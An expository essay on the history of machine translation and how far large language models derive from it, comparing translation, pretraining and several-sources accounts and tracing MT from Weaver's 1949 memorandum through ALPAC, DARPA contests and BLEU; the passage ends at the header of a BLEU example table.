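# Machine translation and the origins of large language models

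## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text from one human language into another by computer. Research on it began in earnest after the Second World War. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained first on a broad mass of text and then on examples of how to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, which can answer questions, write programs, summarise documents and translate. The two technologies have several parts in common, but writers on their history disagree about how much LLMs owe to MT. Some hold that translation research worked out the main methods behind LLMs. Others hold that LLMs come mainly from training to predict the next word of ordinary text, which requires no translations.

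Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, makes one of the strongest claims for what language AI owes to translation. Yamada calls translation the "central laboratory" of language AI, where researchers tested language understanding, the conversion of one sequence of words into another, attention (a way for a network to draw on the relevant positions of a text at each step), word representations that depend on context, and the handling of many languages. Yamada's larger subject is the pay and recognition due to translators. Yamada soon qualifies the claim, noting that since OpenAI published the first GPT in 2018, the core of LLMs has been pretraining mainly on large amounts of unlabelled monolingual text rather than on translated sentence pairs.

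These two statements are compatible because the laboratory sentence concerns where researchers tried out their methods, while the caveat concerns the text the models were trained on. To judge either, a reader needs some definitions and a rough outline of an LLM's parts.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Pretraining is training on a general task with plentiful data before the model is adapted to the tasks of interest. For LLMs, the general task is next-word prediction. Parallel text is text paired with its translation, usually sentence by sentence. Monolingual text has no paired translation, though a collection of it may contain many languages. An encoder-decoder is a network with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output; it is the standard design for MT. A decoder-only model has no encoder and treats input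 and output as one running text.

The term "language model" has stayed in use while most of the things it referred to have been replaced. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) compares it to the ship of Theseus, which kept its name as every plank was replaced. The study searched 7,650 papers from ten conferences on language processing. Language models were mentioned in 35 percent of the papers at the first conference, in 2020, and 84 percent at the last, in late 2023. Use of the term within papers also grew, far faster than the rising share of papers would predict, while specific models were named no more often than before. So "language models came out of speech recognition" may be true of the word-counting models of 1980 but not of a chatbot of 2026.

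### The parts of an LLM

An LLM has a training objective, a network design, a vocabulary, a body of training text, and a later round of training on instructions and ratings. Builders can change any one of these without changing the others, and each has its own history.

The objective is next-word prediction. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of each word's probability given all the words before it.

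P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". The field's standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), illustrates this with an imaginary model that continues the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all", it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability that the text continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. To train a model, a program runs through real text, looks up the probability the model gave to each next word, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT this way in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They maximised the sum of the logarithms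 of these probabilities over their whole collection of text, which is equivalent to maximising their product.

The network design determines how a model turns the preceding words into probabilities for the next word. Most LLMs descend from the Transformer, a 2017 design built on attention, but predicting the next word does not require it. Language models that counted short sequences of words existed decades earlier.

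The words in the formula are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve words of a German title by Einstein.

Any written text can be used for training. The largest open models are trained mainly on public web pages, filtered for quality, along with books, encyclopedias and computer code.

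A model pretrained on such text continues documents and does not necessarily do what someone asks. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT, in which the model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and instead continued in English with the small dog crossing the road. Developers now add up to three further stages of training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses, including translation requests. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In the last stage, it is rewarded for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics.

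The first GPT and Soofi S, two models eight years apart, show how freely the parts vary. Soofi S is a German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists its training data source by source.

| Part | First GPT (2018) | Soofi S (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the next token | Predict the next token |
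| Network | 12-layer decoder-only Transformer | 52 layers, 6 of them with attention |
| Vocabulary | Word pieces built with 40,000 merges of characters | The token set of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |
| Training text | Over 7,000 unpublished books | About 27 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, German and other text |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on labelled examples, one task at a time | None in the base model, though pretraining already includes instruction-style text |

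The objective is the only row that did not change. Soofi S relates words to one another mostly through Mamba-2, a mechanism that carries a fixed-size summary along the text, and uses attention in only a few layers. The claim "LLMs came from translation" is therefore too vague to check until someone specifies which part of an LLM came from translation.

### What parallel and monolingual text can teach

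Jurafsky and Martin illustrate machine translation with the English sentence "The green witch arrived" and its Spanish translation, "Llegó la bruja verde", which is word for word "arrived the witch green". From many such pairs, a model can learn that "bruja" means "witch", that a Spanish sentence can begin with its verb, and that the adjective comes after the noun. From a large amount of Spanish text alone, it can also learn the order of noun and adjective, and that "bruja" goes with "la" and not "el". But it can't learn from the Spanish sentence alone that it means the same as the English one.

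Training on pairs uses almost the same formula as before. An MT system learns to maximise the probability of the target sentence y given the source sentence x:

P(y₁, …, y_m | x₁, …, x_n) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

A machine translation (MT) system predicts the next word, as a language model does, but it can also use the source sentence. Jurafsky and Martin accordingly describe its decoder as essentially a conditional language model. Translation and next-word prediction are therefore less distinct than they sound. An MT system differs from an LLM in pretraining because it always has a source sentence to work from, and because little text comes paired with a translation.

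Parallel corpora are far smaller than the text Soofi S was trained on. The proceedings of the European Parliament yield between 400,000 and 2 million sentences in each of 21 languages, and the United Nations corpus holds about 10 million sentences in six. ParaCrawl, gathered from the web, has 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other European languages. At a rough guess of fifty tokens per pair, ParaCrawl would contain some 11 billion tokens, or about 0.04 percent of Soofi S's training text.

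Monolingual text also covers a wider range of subjects than sentence pairs do. To fill in the word after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", a model has to have learned that these are flowers. Other gaps require knowing the square root of 4 or who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Sentence pairs contain facts too, but two of their main sources, parliamentary debates and film subtitles, are a narrow sample of what people write.

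Researchers convert each of the two kinds of text into the other. In backtranslation, a standard MT technique, they start with a small parallel corpus and a large amount of text in the target language only. They train a system on the parallel corpus to translate from target to source, then run it on the target-language text. This produces artificial pairs, each with a genuine target sentence and a machine-made source sentence. Jurafsky and Martin cite an estimate that these pairs bring about two thirds of the gain from the same amount of natural parallel text.

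Good German text is much scarcer than good English text, so the training data for Soofi S includes English web documents machine-translated into German and treated as ordinary German prose. Natural and translated German together make up 7.2 percent of the first and longest phase of training. The translations are not paired sentence by sentence with their English originals, as they would be in parallel text. Text classed as monolingual can therefore still include the work of translators or translation programs.

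### Three meanings of the claim

The claim that LLMs came from translation can mean that researchers came upon the ideas while trying to improve translation, that they tested the ideas on translation, wherever the ideas came from, or that translations served as training material. Yamada makes all three claims within a few paragraphs, declaring in a heading that the Transformer was born of translation, discussing testing in the laboratory sentence, and concluding that translation data have been a foundational resource of language AI. The caveat about monolingual text limits only the third claim.

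The first GPT shows that the claim can be true of a model in one sense and false in another. Its network was a variant of the Transformer, which the designers had tested successfully on translation between English and German and between English and French. But its training text was a collection of books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance, with no paired translations. None of the twelve datasets on which Radford and colleagues reported results tested translation; they covered inference between sentences, question answering, similarity of meaning and classification.

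Soofi S is nearly the reverse case. Its training data includes machine-translated German, but its objective, next-word prediction, did not come from translation research. Jurafsky and Martin trace next-word prediction to Claude Shannon's work on information in the late 1940s, and the term "language model" to a speech recognition group at IBM.

Each meaning of the claim needs different evidence. If the claim is about training material, the first thing to check is the list of training data, but this is often unavailable because companies with closed models seldom publish it. Even a complete list shows only that translations were present. Finding out whether they mattered requires training models with and without them and comparing the results. Even a small share of parallel text may matter. Yamada cites 2025 experiments by Lin, Martins and Schütze in which relatively small amounts helped multilingual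 LLMs. Experiments can also compare training objectives. In 2018, Radford and colleagues still described language modelling and translation as rival ways to pretrain a network, each better on some tasks.

Claims about testing are the easiest to check, since papers name their test sets. For the Transformer, these included two translation tasks from the 2014 edition of WMT, a yearly workshop, now a conference, where MT groups compare systems on common data. Testing an idea on translation does not show that it needed translation to succeed, or that another task would have served worse. When Radford and colleagues explain why they chose the Transformer, they mention its strong results on document generation and parsing (the analysis of grammatical structure) as well as translation. They wanted a model with a better memory for words far back in the text.

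The hardest question to settle is whether an idea arose in translation research. The motivation stated in the original paper is good evidence, though authors write their introductions after they know what worked. Participants' testimony also helps, though they have a stake in who gets the credit. In *Translation in the Wild*, Balashov (2025) holds that all the landmark steps towards generative AI came out of MT within three years, and quotes Philipp Koehn, a leading MT researcher. In Koehn's admittedly exaggerated telling, a wave of young newcomers from deep learning used MT to show that their methods worked, and then left it for "bigger and better things". Balashov offers this as support for translation's priority, but it sounds at least as much like outsiders using MT as a testing ground for methods they had brought with them.

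Independent discovery can also weaken a claim about origins, even when every other kind of evidence supports it. If people working on another problem reached the same idea, translation was one route to it and perhaps not a necessary one. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent the meanings of words, have this kind of history. Jurafsky and Martin trace the intuition behind them to work from around the 1950s in linguistics, by Zellig Harris and Martin Joos, in information retrieval, and in psychology, where Charles Osgood and colleagues treated a word's meaning as a point in space.

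## Three accounts of where large language models came from

Writers who trace the origins of LLMs fall roughly into three groups. Some think the methods behind the models were developed mainly in translation research (the translation account). Others credit next-word prediction on huge amounts of monolingual text (the pretraining account). Still others trace the components to many tasks, none of them central (the several-sources account). Few writers belong wholly to one group. Yamada argues for the translation account while conceding the main point about pretraining, and Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, gives evidence for both the pretraining and several-sources accounts.

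### The translation account

Andrew Ng, who started the Google Brain research team, argues that many technical breakthroughs in language processing came from the study of translation because of US military funding. He made this argument in *The Unlikely Roots of Large Language Models*, a letter published in the AI newsletter The Batch in about August 2023. Military intelligence agencies had foreign text and recorded speech to analyse, and for decades they paid for research on machine translation and speech recognition. Researchers therefore gave these two applications more attention than other uses of language processing.

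Ng gives three examples. The 2017 Transformer paper introduced a technique for turning a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, and Ng thinks a chatbot does something similar when it turns a prompt into a response. BLEU, introduced in 2002, automatically scores how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and developers still occasionally apply it to LLMs. Subword tokens became popular after a 2015 paper by Sennrich and colleagues, who wanted a system that could translate words missing from its training data. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges those that often occur together. A system that has learned "token" and "ization" can then try to translate "tokenization".

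Byte pair encoding is the strongest of these examples, because it produced the vocabulary of the first GPT. BLEU is a weaker one, because it measures a model's output and is not part of the model. The likeness between translating a sentence and answering a prompt is loose, since a decoder-only model continues a text. Ng also does not mention that if funding drew researchers to translation, their discoveries would cluster there even if another task could have prompted the same ideas. Ng compares the case to LED lights, which Ng credits to research into space travel, although LEDs do not depend on space travel.

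The University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* (2025), an essay first published in The Conversation on 10 March 2025, calls a language model that Google published in 2007 the "unmistakeable forebear" of today's LLMs, although it worked from word counts and had no neural network. Google trained the model on trillions of words with more than a thousand computers, and it formed part of Google Translate. The essay also briefly covers Shannon and the 1970s and 1980s, when people began using language models for translation and speech recognition. It adds that transformers were originally for translation too.

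Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) make the same argument at length in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. They date the "first era" of LLMs to a 2005 talk by Franz Och, a translation researcher who had joined Google the year before. Och showed a chart plotting the accuracy of Google's translations against the number of training words. Each doubling of the training text raised accuracy by about the same amount, up to a system trained on more than a trillion words. One of the paper's authors, who attended the talk, recalls that the results left the audience visibly shaken. Saphra and colleagues print Och's chart alongside one from 2020 that relates the training data of neural LLMs to their performance, and the two curves follow a similar law.

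Translation systems of that period gave each candidate translation two scores. A translation model, trained on parallel text, estimated how well the candidate fitted the source sentence. A language model, which could be trained on any text in the target language, estimated how probable the candidate was as a sentence of that language. Google's 2007 model was a scaled-up version of this language model. It supports the pretraining account almost as well as the translation account, since it predicted words, learned from monolingual text and improved with scale.

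Saphra and colleagues call it an LLM "in an important sense" because its 2 trillion training tokens are comparable to the training data of modern models. They grant that language models were first used in speech recognition and that the early ones were rarely standalone products. For the neural period, they claim more broadly that work on translation produced innovations that changed all of machine learning, citing encoder-decoder networks, attention and the Transformer. One of the paper's four authors, Kyunghyun Cho, co-wrote the 2014 paper that brought attention into translation. Another, Adam Lopez, works at Edinburgh, so the paper and the Edinburgh essay are probably not independent accounts.

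Yamada adds the work of translators to this history. Many of them use a translation memory, a database that stores each segment of a source text beside its translation. It helps them keep their terms consistent, but each entry also pairs an input with a desired output, which is the form of data that supervised learning requires. Translators thought they were delivering texts, while the industry cut those texts into segments, stored them and reused them. Statistical and then neural systems learned from such pairs. Yamada holds that the Transformer was "designed, evaluated, and disseminated within the problem of translation", and concludes that translators' labour is the foundation of the history of generative AI.

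Together these writers make a fairly strong argument that translation research was the main place where people learned to build LLMs. Translation had funding, paired data and an automatic score, so it attracted a disproportionate share of researchers' effort. Encoder-decoder networks, attention, the Transformer and the subword tokens of LLMs all came into use through papers on translation, and nearly every LLM uses at least two of them. Calling translation the main place also assumes that nothing equally important came from elsewhere. Balashov fully accepts this assumption when he derives all the landmark steps from MT, but Saphra and colleagues do not, since they trace the use of language models to speech recognition.

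### The pretraining account

In presenting the first GPT, Radford and colleagues argued for pretraining because raw text is abundant but labelled examples for any particular task are scarce. Sentence pairs are one kind of labelled example, with the translation as the label. Next-word prediction needs no labels, so it can use almost any text. The question in 2018 was whether a model trained only to predict the next word would be any good at other tasks.

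Radford and colleagues pretrained one network on books, then adapted it to each task by adding a single output layer and a few marker tokens. The adapted model beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 datasets, often against systems designed for a single task. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it beat the previous best result by 8.9 percentage points.

Radford and colleagues named two earlier efforts as the closest to their own, one by Dai and Le in 2015 and one by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder. Both had pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it to classify texts. Howard, posting on the forum Hacker News as jph00, has since argued that the critical step was to pretrain a general-purpose model on a large corpus, which Dai and Le had missed and he and Ruder then took. Howard is claiming priority for his own work, but the GPT paper shows that its designers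 knew that work and built on the same method. Translation plays no part in this history.

OpenAI's later models made the argument stronger. Gundersen points out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could summarise, answer questions about a passage and translate without any fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers applied GPT-3 to every task in their paper without changing its parameters. Translation had become one of the things a model could do after learning to continue text. Gundersen also cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which attributes the model's exam results mainly to pretraining and finds that later training on human feedback did not significantly affect them. Gundersen writes of today's models that "in essence, every model is the same": a large Transformer-style network pretrained on next-word prediction at massive scale.

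Review articles often tell the history the same way. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) starts with models that predicted a word from the few words before it. Neural networks then eased the shortage of data by turning words into vectors, attention let a model use words a long way back, and the Transformer made it practical to train deeper models. Pretraining on large corpora came next. This history includes each advance because it improved prediction or allowed training on more text, whatever task its inventors had in mind.

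Some researchers remember the change mainly as one of scale. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes translation research, for an oral history in 2025. Sam Bowman, who used to check entries to a public ranking of language systems, recalls that the results were increasingly "old or simple ideas scaled up". He describes GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, as "not really coming from the NLP community". The industry researchers who worked on scaling had never had close ties to academic NLP, and academics saw them as outsiders. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the subjects of former students' dissertations and thought that five years of a student's work might now take a month.

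In the same oral history, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's designers, stressing to a group of academics that the design used no insights from language. The design could still have drawn heavily on translation research, because translation researchers had also had little success with such insights. According to Saphra and colleagues, Google's last translation system before neural networks was still a lookup table of phrases, and years of work on grammar and meaning had led to no lasting inventions.

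According to the pretraining account, LLMs differ from earlier language systems in their breadth, which comes from predicting the next word over an enormous range of text. This training requires no translations, and even Yamada acknowledges, in a caveat about monolingual text, that parallel corpora are not the main material of GPT-type models. On this account, pretraining at scale was the essential step, and a different network could have been used.

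The first GPT paper gives a reason to doubt that the network was so replaceable. Radford and colleagues credited part of their success to the Transformer. Earlier efforts at pretraining and fine-tuning had used LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, and Radford and colleagues thought this had limited those models to short-range predictions. By their account, the pretraining recipe already existed and worked much better once it had a network that Google's researchers had first tested on translation. A supporter of pretraining can reply that the Transformer was only the first network to scale well, and that a model such as Soofi S now manages with attention in a few of its layers. That is good evidence about 2026, but it does not show how far GPT would have got in 2018 without the Transformer.

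### The several-sources account

Xiaochang Li, a communication scholar at Stanford, places the turning point in speech recognition rather than translation, and well before neural networks. Li's *Divination Engines* (2026) traces text prediction from the mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 calculated probabilities for successive letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, through Shannon to chatbots. In this history, the decisive change came when engineers stopped trying to give computers a knowledge of language and settled for predicting patterns in data. Li locates that change above all in the work of a group at IBM from 1972. Li's project summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science quotes the group's motto, "There's no data like more data."

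In Li's history, translation was the harder test of a statistical approach that already existed. Green (2026), reviewing the book, describes two routes by which that approach reached language research. One was a series of joint workshops on speech and language that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored from 1989 to 1994. The other was IBM's project to translate from French into English, although none of its researchers spoke French. Sceptics could dismiss success in speech recognition as engineering with sound waves, but they found translation much harder to dismiss because it seemed to require understanding meaning.

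Li's history is closer to a story of one origin than of many, but it gives speech recognition the place that others give to translation. It traces an attitude to data more than a mechanism. As Green notes, neural networks have since overtaken the statistical models that IBM's approach produced, so Li can explain why researchers were ready to train on ever more text but not how the Transformer works.

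Histories that trace each component separately give stronger support to the view that large language models had several sources. Gundersen's is the most detailed, and the table lists its main steps with the problem researchers were working on at each.

| Step | Date | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a concept across many units of a network | 1986 | How neural networks learn and generalise |
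| Neural language model | 2003 | Predicting the next word |
| Training a deep network on a very large dataset with graphics chips | 2012 | Classifying images |
| Fast training of word vectors (word2vec) | 2013 | Predicting neighbouring words |
| Encoder-decoder networks for text | 2013–2014 | Translation |
| Attention | 2010–2014 | Computer vision, then translation |
| Transformer | 2017 | Translation |
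| Training on human preferences | 2017 | Tasks with no simple score, such as cleaning a table |
| The first GPT | 2018 | Inference, question answering, similarity and classification |

Translation appears in three of the nine rows, and all three concern the design of the network. The objective, the word vectors, the demonstration that large networks were worth training, and the use of human preferences came from other problems. Pretraining also has mixed origins. Gundersen finds unsupervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning in a 2006 paper on deep networks in general, and holds that what was new in GPT was the scale at which OpenAI applied it to language. Radford and colleagues listed earlier uses of pretraining in image classification, speech recognition and translation. In the last case, translation benefited from pretraining.

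Counting rows is a crude measure, and the result depends on who chose them. Gundersen calls the history stylised and one of many ways to tell the story. It grew out of a study of attention, which should favour translation, but it leaves out tokenization, where translation has one of its best claims. The list could easily change. Howard, commenting on Gundersen's history, would add the 2015 paper by Dai and Le and memory networks, a design Howard considers a missing piece in the story of attention.

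Other writers have arrived at a similar sequence. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) runs from the LSTM and word2vec to the translation systems of 2014, and then to the Transformer, which it presents as a way to avoid reading one word at a time. A May 2026 post on the blog New Savanna takes translation as the natural starting point for the subject because the computational study of language began with it in the 1950s. The post traces the way LLMs represent the meaning of single words to document retrieval in the 1960s and 1970s. One can therefore believe that translation started the field and still deny that it supplied most of the components of LLMs.

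The argument for several sources needs less evidence than its rivals. An LLM has separable parts whose histories begin in different tasks, so no single task was the laboratory of LLMs. Both premises look sound, but the conclusion is a little stronger than they allow, because some tasks may have contributed more than others. On Gundersen's list, translation supplied three of the nine steps, more than any other single task.

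### Where the accounts disagree

Everyone agrees that the mathematics of next-word prediction is older than its use on computers for speech recognition and translation, but not on who made it into a working technology. The University of Edinburgh essay names translation and speech recognition together as the uses that popularised language models in the 1970s and 1980s. Li puts speech recognition first by more than a decade, and Saphra and colleagues also put it first. If speech recognition did come first, translation researchers' remaining claim is that they were the first to make language models very large, which Google's 2005 and 2007 results support. Whether that matters depends on how much an enormous table of word counts has in common with a neural network that can answer questions.

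Yamada credits translation research with both attention and the Transformer. Gundersen cites computer vision papers from 2010 onward that used attention before anyone had applied it to translation. According to Gundersen, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio barely used the word "attention" in describing their 2014 work, and wrote instead of a search through the source sentence. They were trying to solve a translation problem: a network had to squeeze a long sentence into a fixed-length vector. They may have borrowed the idea of attention or reached it on their own. No one disputes that the Transformer's designers tested it on translation, but they may have had in mind either translation in particular or any task that turns one sequence into another.

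Translation and next-word prediction both force a network to build contextual representations, which are vectors for words that change with the sentence. Gundersen cites a 2017 paper that took such vectors from a translation network and a 2018 paper, on a model called ELMo, that took them from language models. A translated sentence might teach a network more, because a good translation has to preserve the whole meaning, but next-word prediction can draw on vastly more sentences. Training both networks on the same amount of text would test the quality of each signal. The pretraining account is a claim about supply as well as quality, so testing it means letting each network train on all the text available to it. The two experiments could easily favour different signals.

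**The source of multilingual ability.** Yamada says that developers use parallel collections such as OPUS and ParaCrawl extensively when they pretrain multilingual models. Saphra and colleagues, although they side with translation on the history of methods, instead credit the "incidental multilinguality" of any large training corpus, which they say is still overwhelmingly English. On their view, a model can handle French because its training data included French web pages, even though no one paired them with English. But some of those pages will be translations of others in the same collection, and a model might learn from these pairs. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to find and remove the translated passages in a training collection, then retrain the model.

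## How much of language research was about translation, 1949 to 2017

Ng's argument about military funding and Yamada's phrase "central laboratory" both imply that translation took up a large share of language research. This can be checked against budgets, the rules of government contests and several decades of papers. Translation dominated funded work until 1966, then almost disappeared from it in the United States for about twenty years. By the 2000s it was again one of the most common subjects in the field.

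### Weaver's memorandum

Warren Weaver directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity that funded a lot of scientific research. In 1947 he asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, whether a computer might translate. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for that. Weaver persisted, and in July 1949 he circulated a memorandum, *Translation*, with four suggestions.

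Weaver's starting point was ambiguous words. Someone reading a book through a slit one word wide can't tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". If the slit also shows N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver asked how small N could be, and guessed that it might be zero for words such as "he" and large only for some nouns, verbs and adjectives. He also wondered whether a machine should look at the nearest nouns instead of all the nearest words. A dictionary of every possible stretch of text was infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and five words of context on each side, it would need about 2 × 10³⁶ entries.

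The memorandum also cited a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had modelled nerve cells as logical switches. They had proved that a machine with certain feedback loops can deduce any conclusion that follows from a finite set of premises. Weaver inferred that translation must be solvable in principle, at least to the extent that language is logical. Neural networks therefore appear in the founding document of machine translation, but they did not learn from data, and Weaver used them only to argue that translation was possible.

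Code-breaking gave Weaver a more practical idea. During the war a mathematician had deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver inferred that the statistics of letters and their combinations are partly the same in all languages. A Chinese book might then be treated as an English book in a "Chinese code", and Shannon's new theory of communication might help to break it. Weaver thought perfect translation was probably unattainable, but a method with a known percentage of error was possible. His last and favourite suggestion was to look for a structure common to all languages. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting to one another from separate towers, who would do better to go down to a shared basement and talk there.

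Weaver's memorandum certainly started a field, since four groups in Britain and the United States had begun work within two years. Schwartz, in *The History and Promise of Machine Translation*, sees its context window and use of Shannon's theory as forerunners of later word-counting language models and statistical translation. But almost none of Weaver's contemporaries took up the code-breaking approach, and specialists regarded a point-by-point critique by Georges Mounin in 1964 as definitive well into the 1980s. Resemblance alone is weak evidence that the memorandum's statistical ideas led to LLMs.

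### Boom and collapse, 1951 to 1966

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first full-time researcher in machine translation at MIT in 1951. He later estimated that in 1952 the work amounted to about three full-time researchers and $10,000 a year. By 1958 the figures were between 200 and 250 researchers and $3 million worldwide.

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a computer translating 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, writes that the demonstration made the front pages of the New York newspapers and raised hopes that high-quality systems would come soon. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins judges that it had little scientific value but was impressive enough to start large-scale funding in the United States. It also prompted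 projects elsewhere, notably in the Soviet Union.

Translation budgets supported language research in general and produced much that was useful outside translation, although none of the inventions described here is part of an LLM. At the RAND Corporation, David Hays wrote the first parser based on dependency grammar, which describes a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. Victor Yngve's group at MIT produced the first programming language for handling strings of text. At Harvard, researchers developed a program that predicted the grammatical category of each next word in a sentence, a method distantly related to next-word prediction. It often made mistakes because it could follow only the most probable category at each step. A revised version followed every possibility and found several analyses for sentences that seemed perfectly clear.

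Bar-Hillel came to think that the main goal of machine translation was impossible. The survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) has an appendix called *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, whose best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for children or animals, and grammar and a dictionary are not enough to tell which is meant. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel concluded that a program would need a vast store of encyclopedic knowledge to translate such sentences, dismissed the prospect, and recommended that people and machines share the work.

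Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but the assumption that no program could hold enough of it has since proved wrong, because pretraining on trillions of words gives a model much of that knowledge. His box-and-pen example therefore supports both the translation account and the pretraining account. Translation is a demanding test of any language technology because it can require an understanding of boxes and pens, but a collection of sentence pairs is a poor source of that understanding.

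In 1964 the US agencies that paid for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and advised the government to fund aids for human translators and basic research in computational linguistics instead. Hutchins objects that the report unfairly faulted machine translation for needing an editor, since human translations need one too. Few sponsors took that view, and when Nelson (1967) described the report in *Science*, only a small number of US institutions still had translation projects.

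ALPAC's effect is also the best evidence of how central translation had been. Hutchins (1996) points out that the committee was supposed to consider computational linguistics as a whole, but that most funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale translation. The sponsors were the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, so Ng's claim about military and intelligence funding is correct for these years. According to Schwartz, federal money for machine translation almost disappeared for two decades after the report. Work continued in other countries, where the need was more commercial or administrative. A Montreal system translated Canadian weather forecasts starting in 1976, and Japanese computer companies sold translation software in the 1980s.

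### DARPA and the contests

Translation was not the main beneficiary when US defence money returned to language research on a large scale. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland studied about 13,000 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Their topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, produced 100 groups. Two senior researchers named the groups and discarded 27 that had no subject, such as a list of pronouns, leaving 73 topics. A paper counted towards a topic if the model assigned at least a tenth of its text to that topic.

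Anderson and colleagues then counted, for each year from 1980 to 2008, how many people had published in both topics of each pair, and looked for runs of years with similar patterns. They found four periods. From 1980 to 1988 researchers formed communities around language understanding, parsing, dialogue, text generation, formal grammar and dictionaries. From 1989 to 1994 contests run by the US government dominated. Between 1995 and 2001 no year closely resembled any other. From 2002 a new pattern held, with statistical translation as one of several large topics.

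The contests were about tasks other than translation. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), systems read texts and filled in templates about the events described. Only people who entered a system could attend. In the Air Travel Information System contests (ATIS), people asked a computer aloud about flight schedules and fares. DARPA supported both, and in the early 1990s it also paid for some translation research, including IBM's statistical work.

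The contests brought many new people into the field, mostly from speech recognition. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first published in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of the 25 stopped publishing there when the contests ended, and the other nine stayed, mainly by moving to written language. Authors moved from the contest topics into probabilistic methods, and by the mid-2000s from those into statistical translation and the analysis of opinions in text. In this history, they were already using statistics when they took up translation.

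The study has limits that bias it towards this conclusion. It starts in 1980, after the years when translation dominated, and stops before neural translation began. It also tracks the movement of people, so it would miss an idea that spread through reading. The number of authors who kept publishing rose at the time of the contests, but Anderson and colleagues could only presume that funding caused the rise.

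*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the funding changed, drawing on interviews of about an hour each with 26 researchers. The oldest remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required results, and colleagues judging systems by watching demonstrations. One participant said that Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, had insisted on measurements every year. Others credited earlier programme managers with the change. MUC and ATIS had already scored competing systems in the early 1990s, so 2001 may be when scores became a general condition of funding.

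These researchers traced the habit of competing on a shared test chiefly to the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. It was released in 1993 and used to test parsing. Some thought the habit had brought people together to compare methods, while others regretted that funding had been lost for ideas that scored badly at first, including neural networks.

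### BLEU and WMT

Translation went longer without a cheap way to score results. For ALPAC, John Carroll designed two nine-point scales, one for how intelligible a translation was and one for how informative, and applied them to three human and three machine translations of a Russian scientific article. This kind of scoring needs human readers, and a team has to pay them again whenever it changes its system.

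In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human reference translation by counting the word sequences they share. It calculates the proportion of the machine's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A sequence counts only as many times as it appears in the reference. Otherwise "the the the the" would get a perfect single-word score against any reference containing "the". BLEU then combines the four proportions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product.

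BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. It is 1 if the machine's version is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the machine's version. Suppose the reference is "the green witch arrived late last night", which has seven words. The table shows the scores of three made-up translations.

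| Machine's version | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
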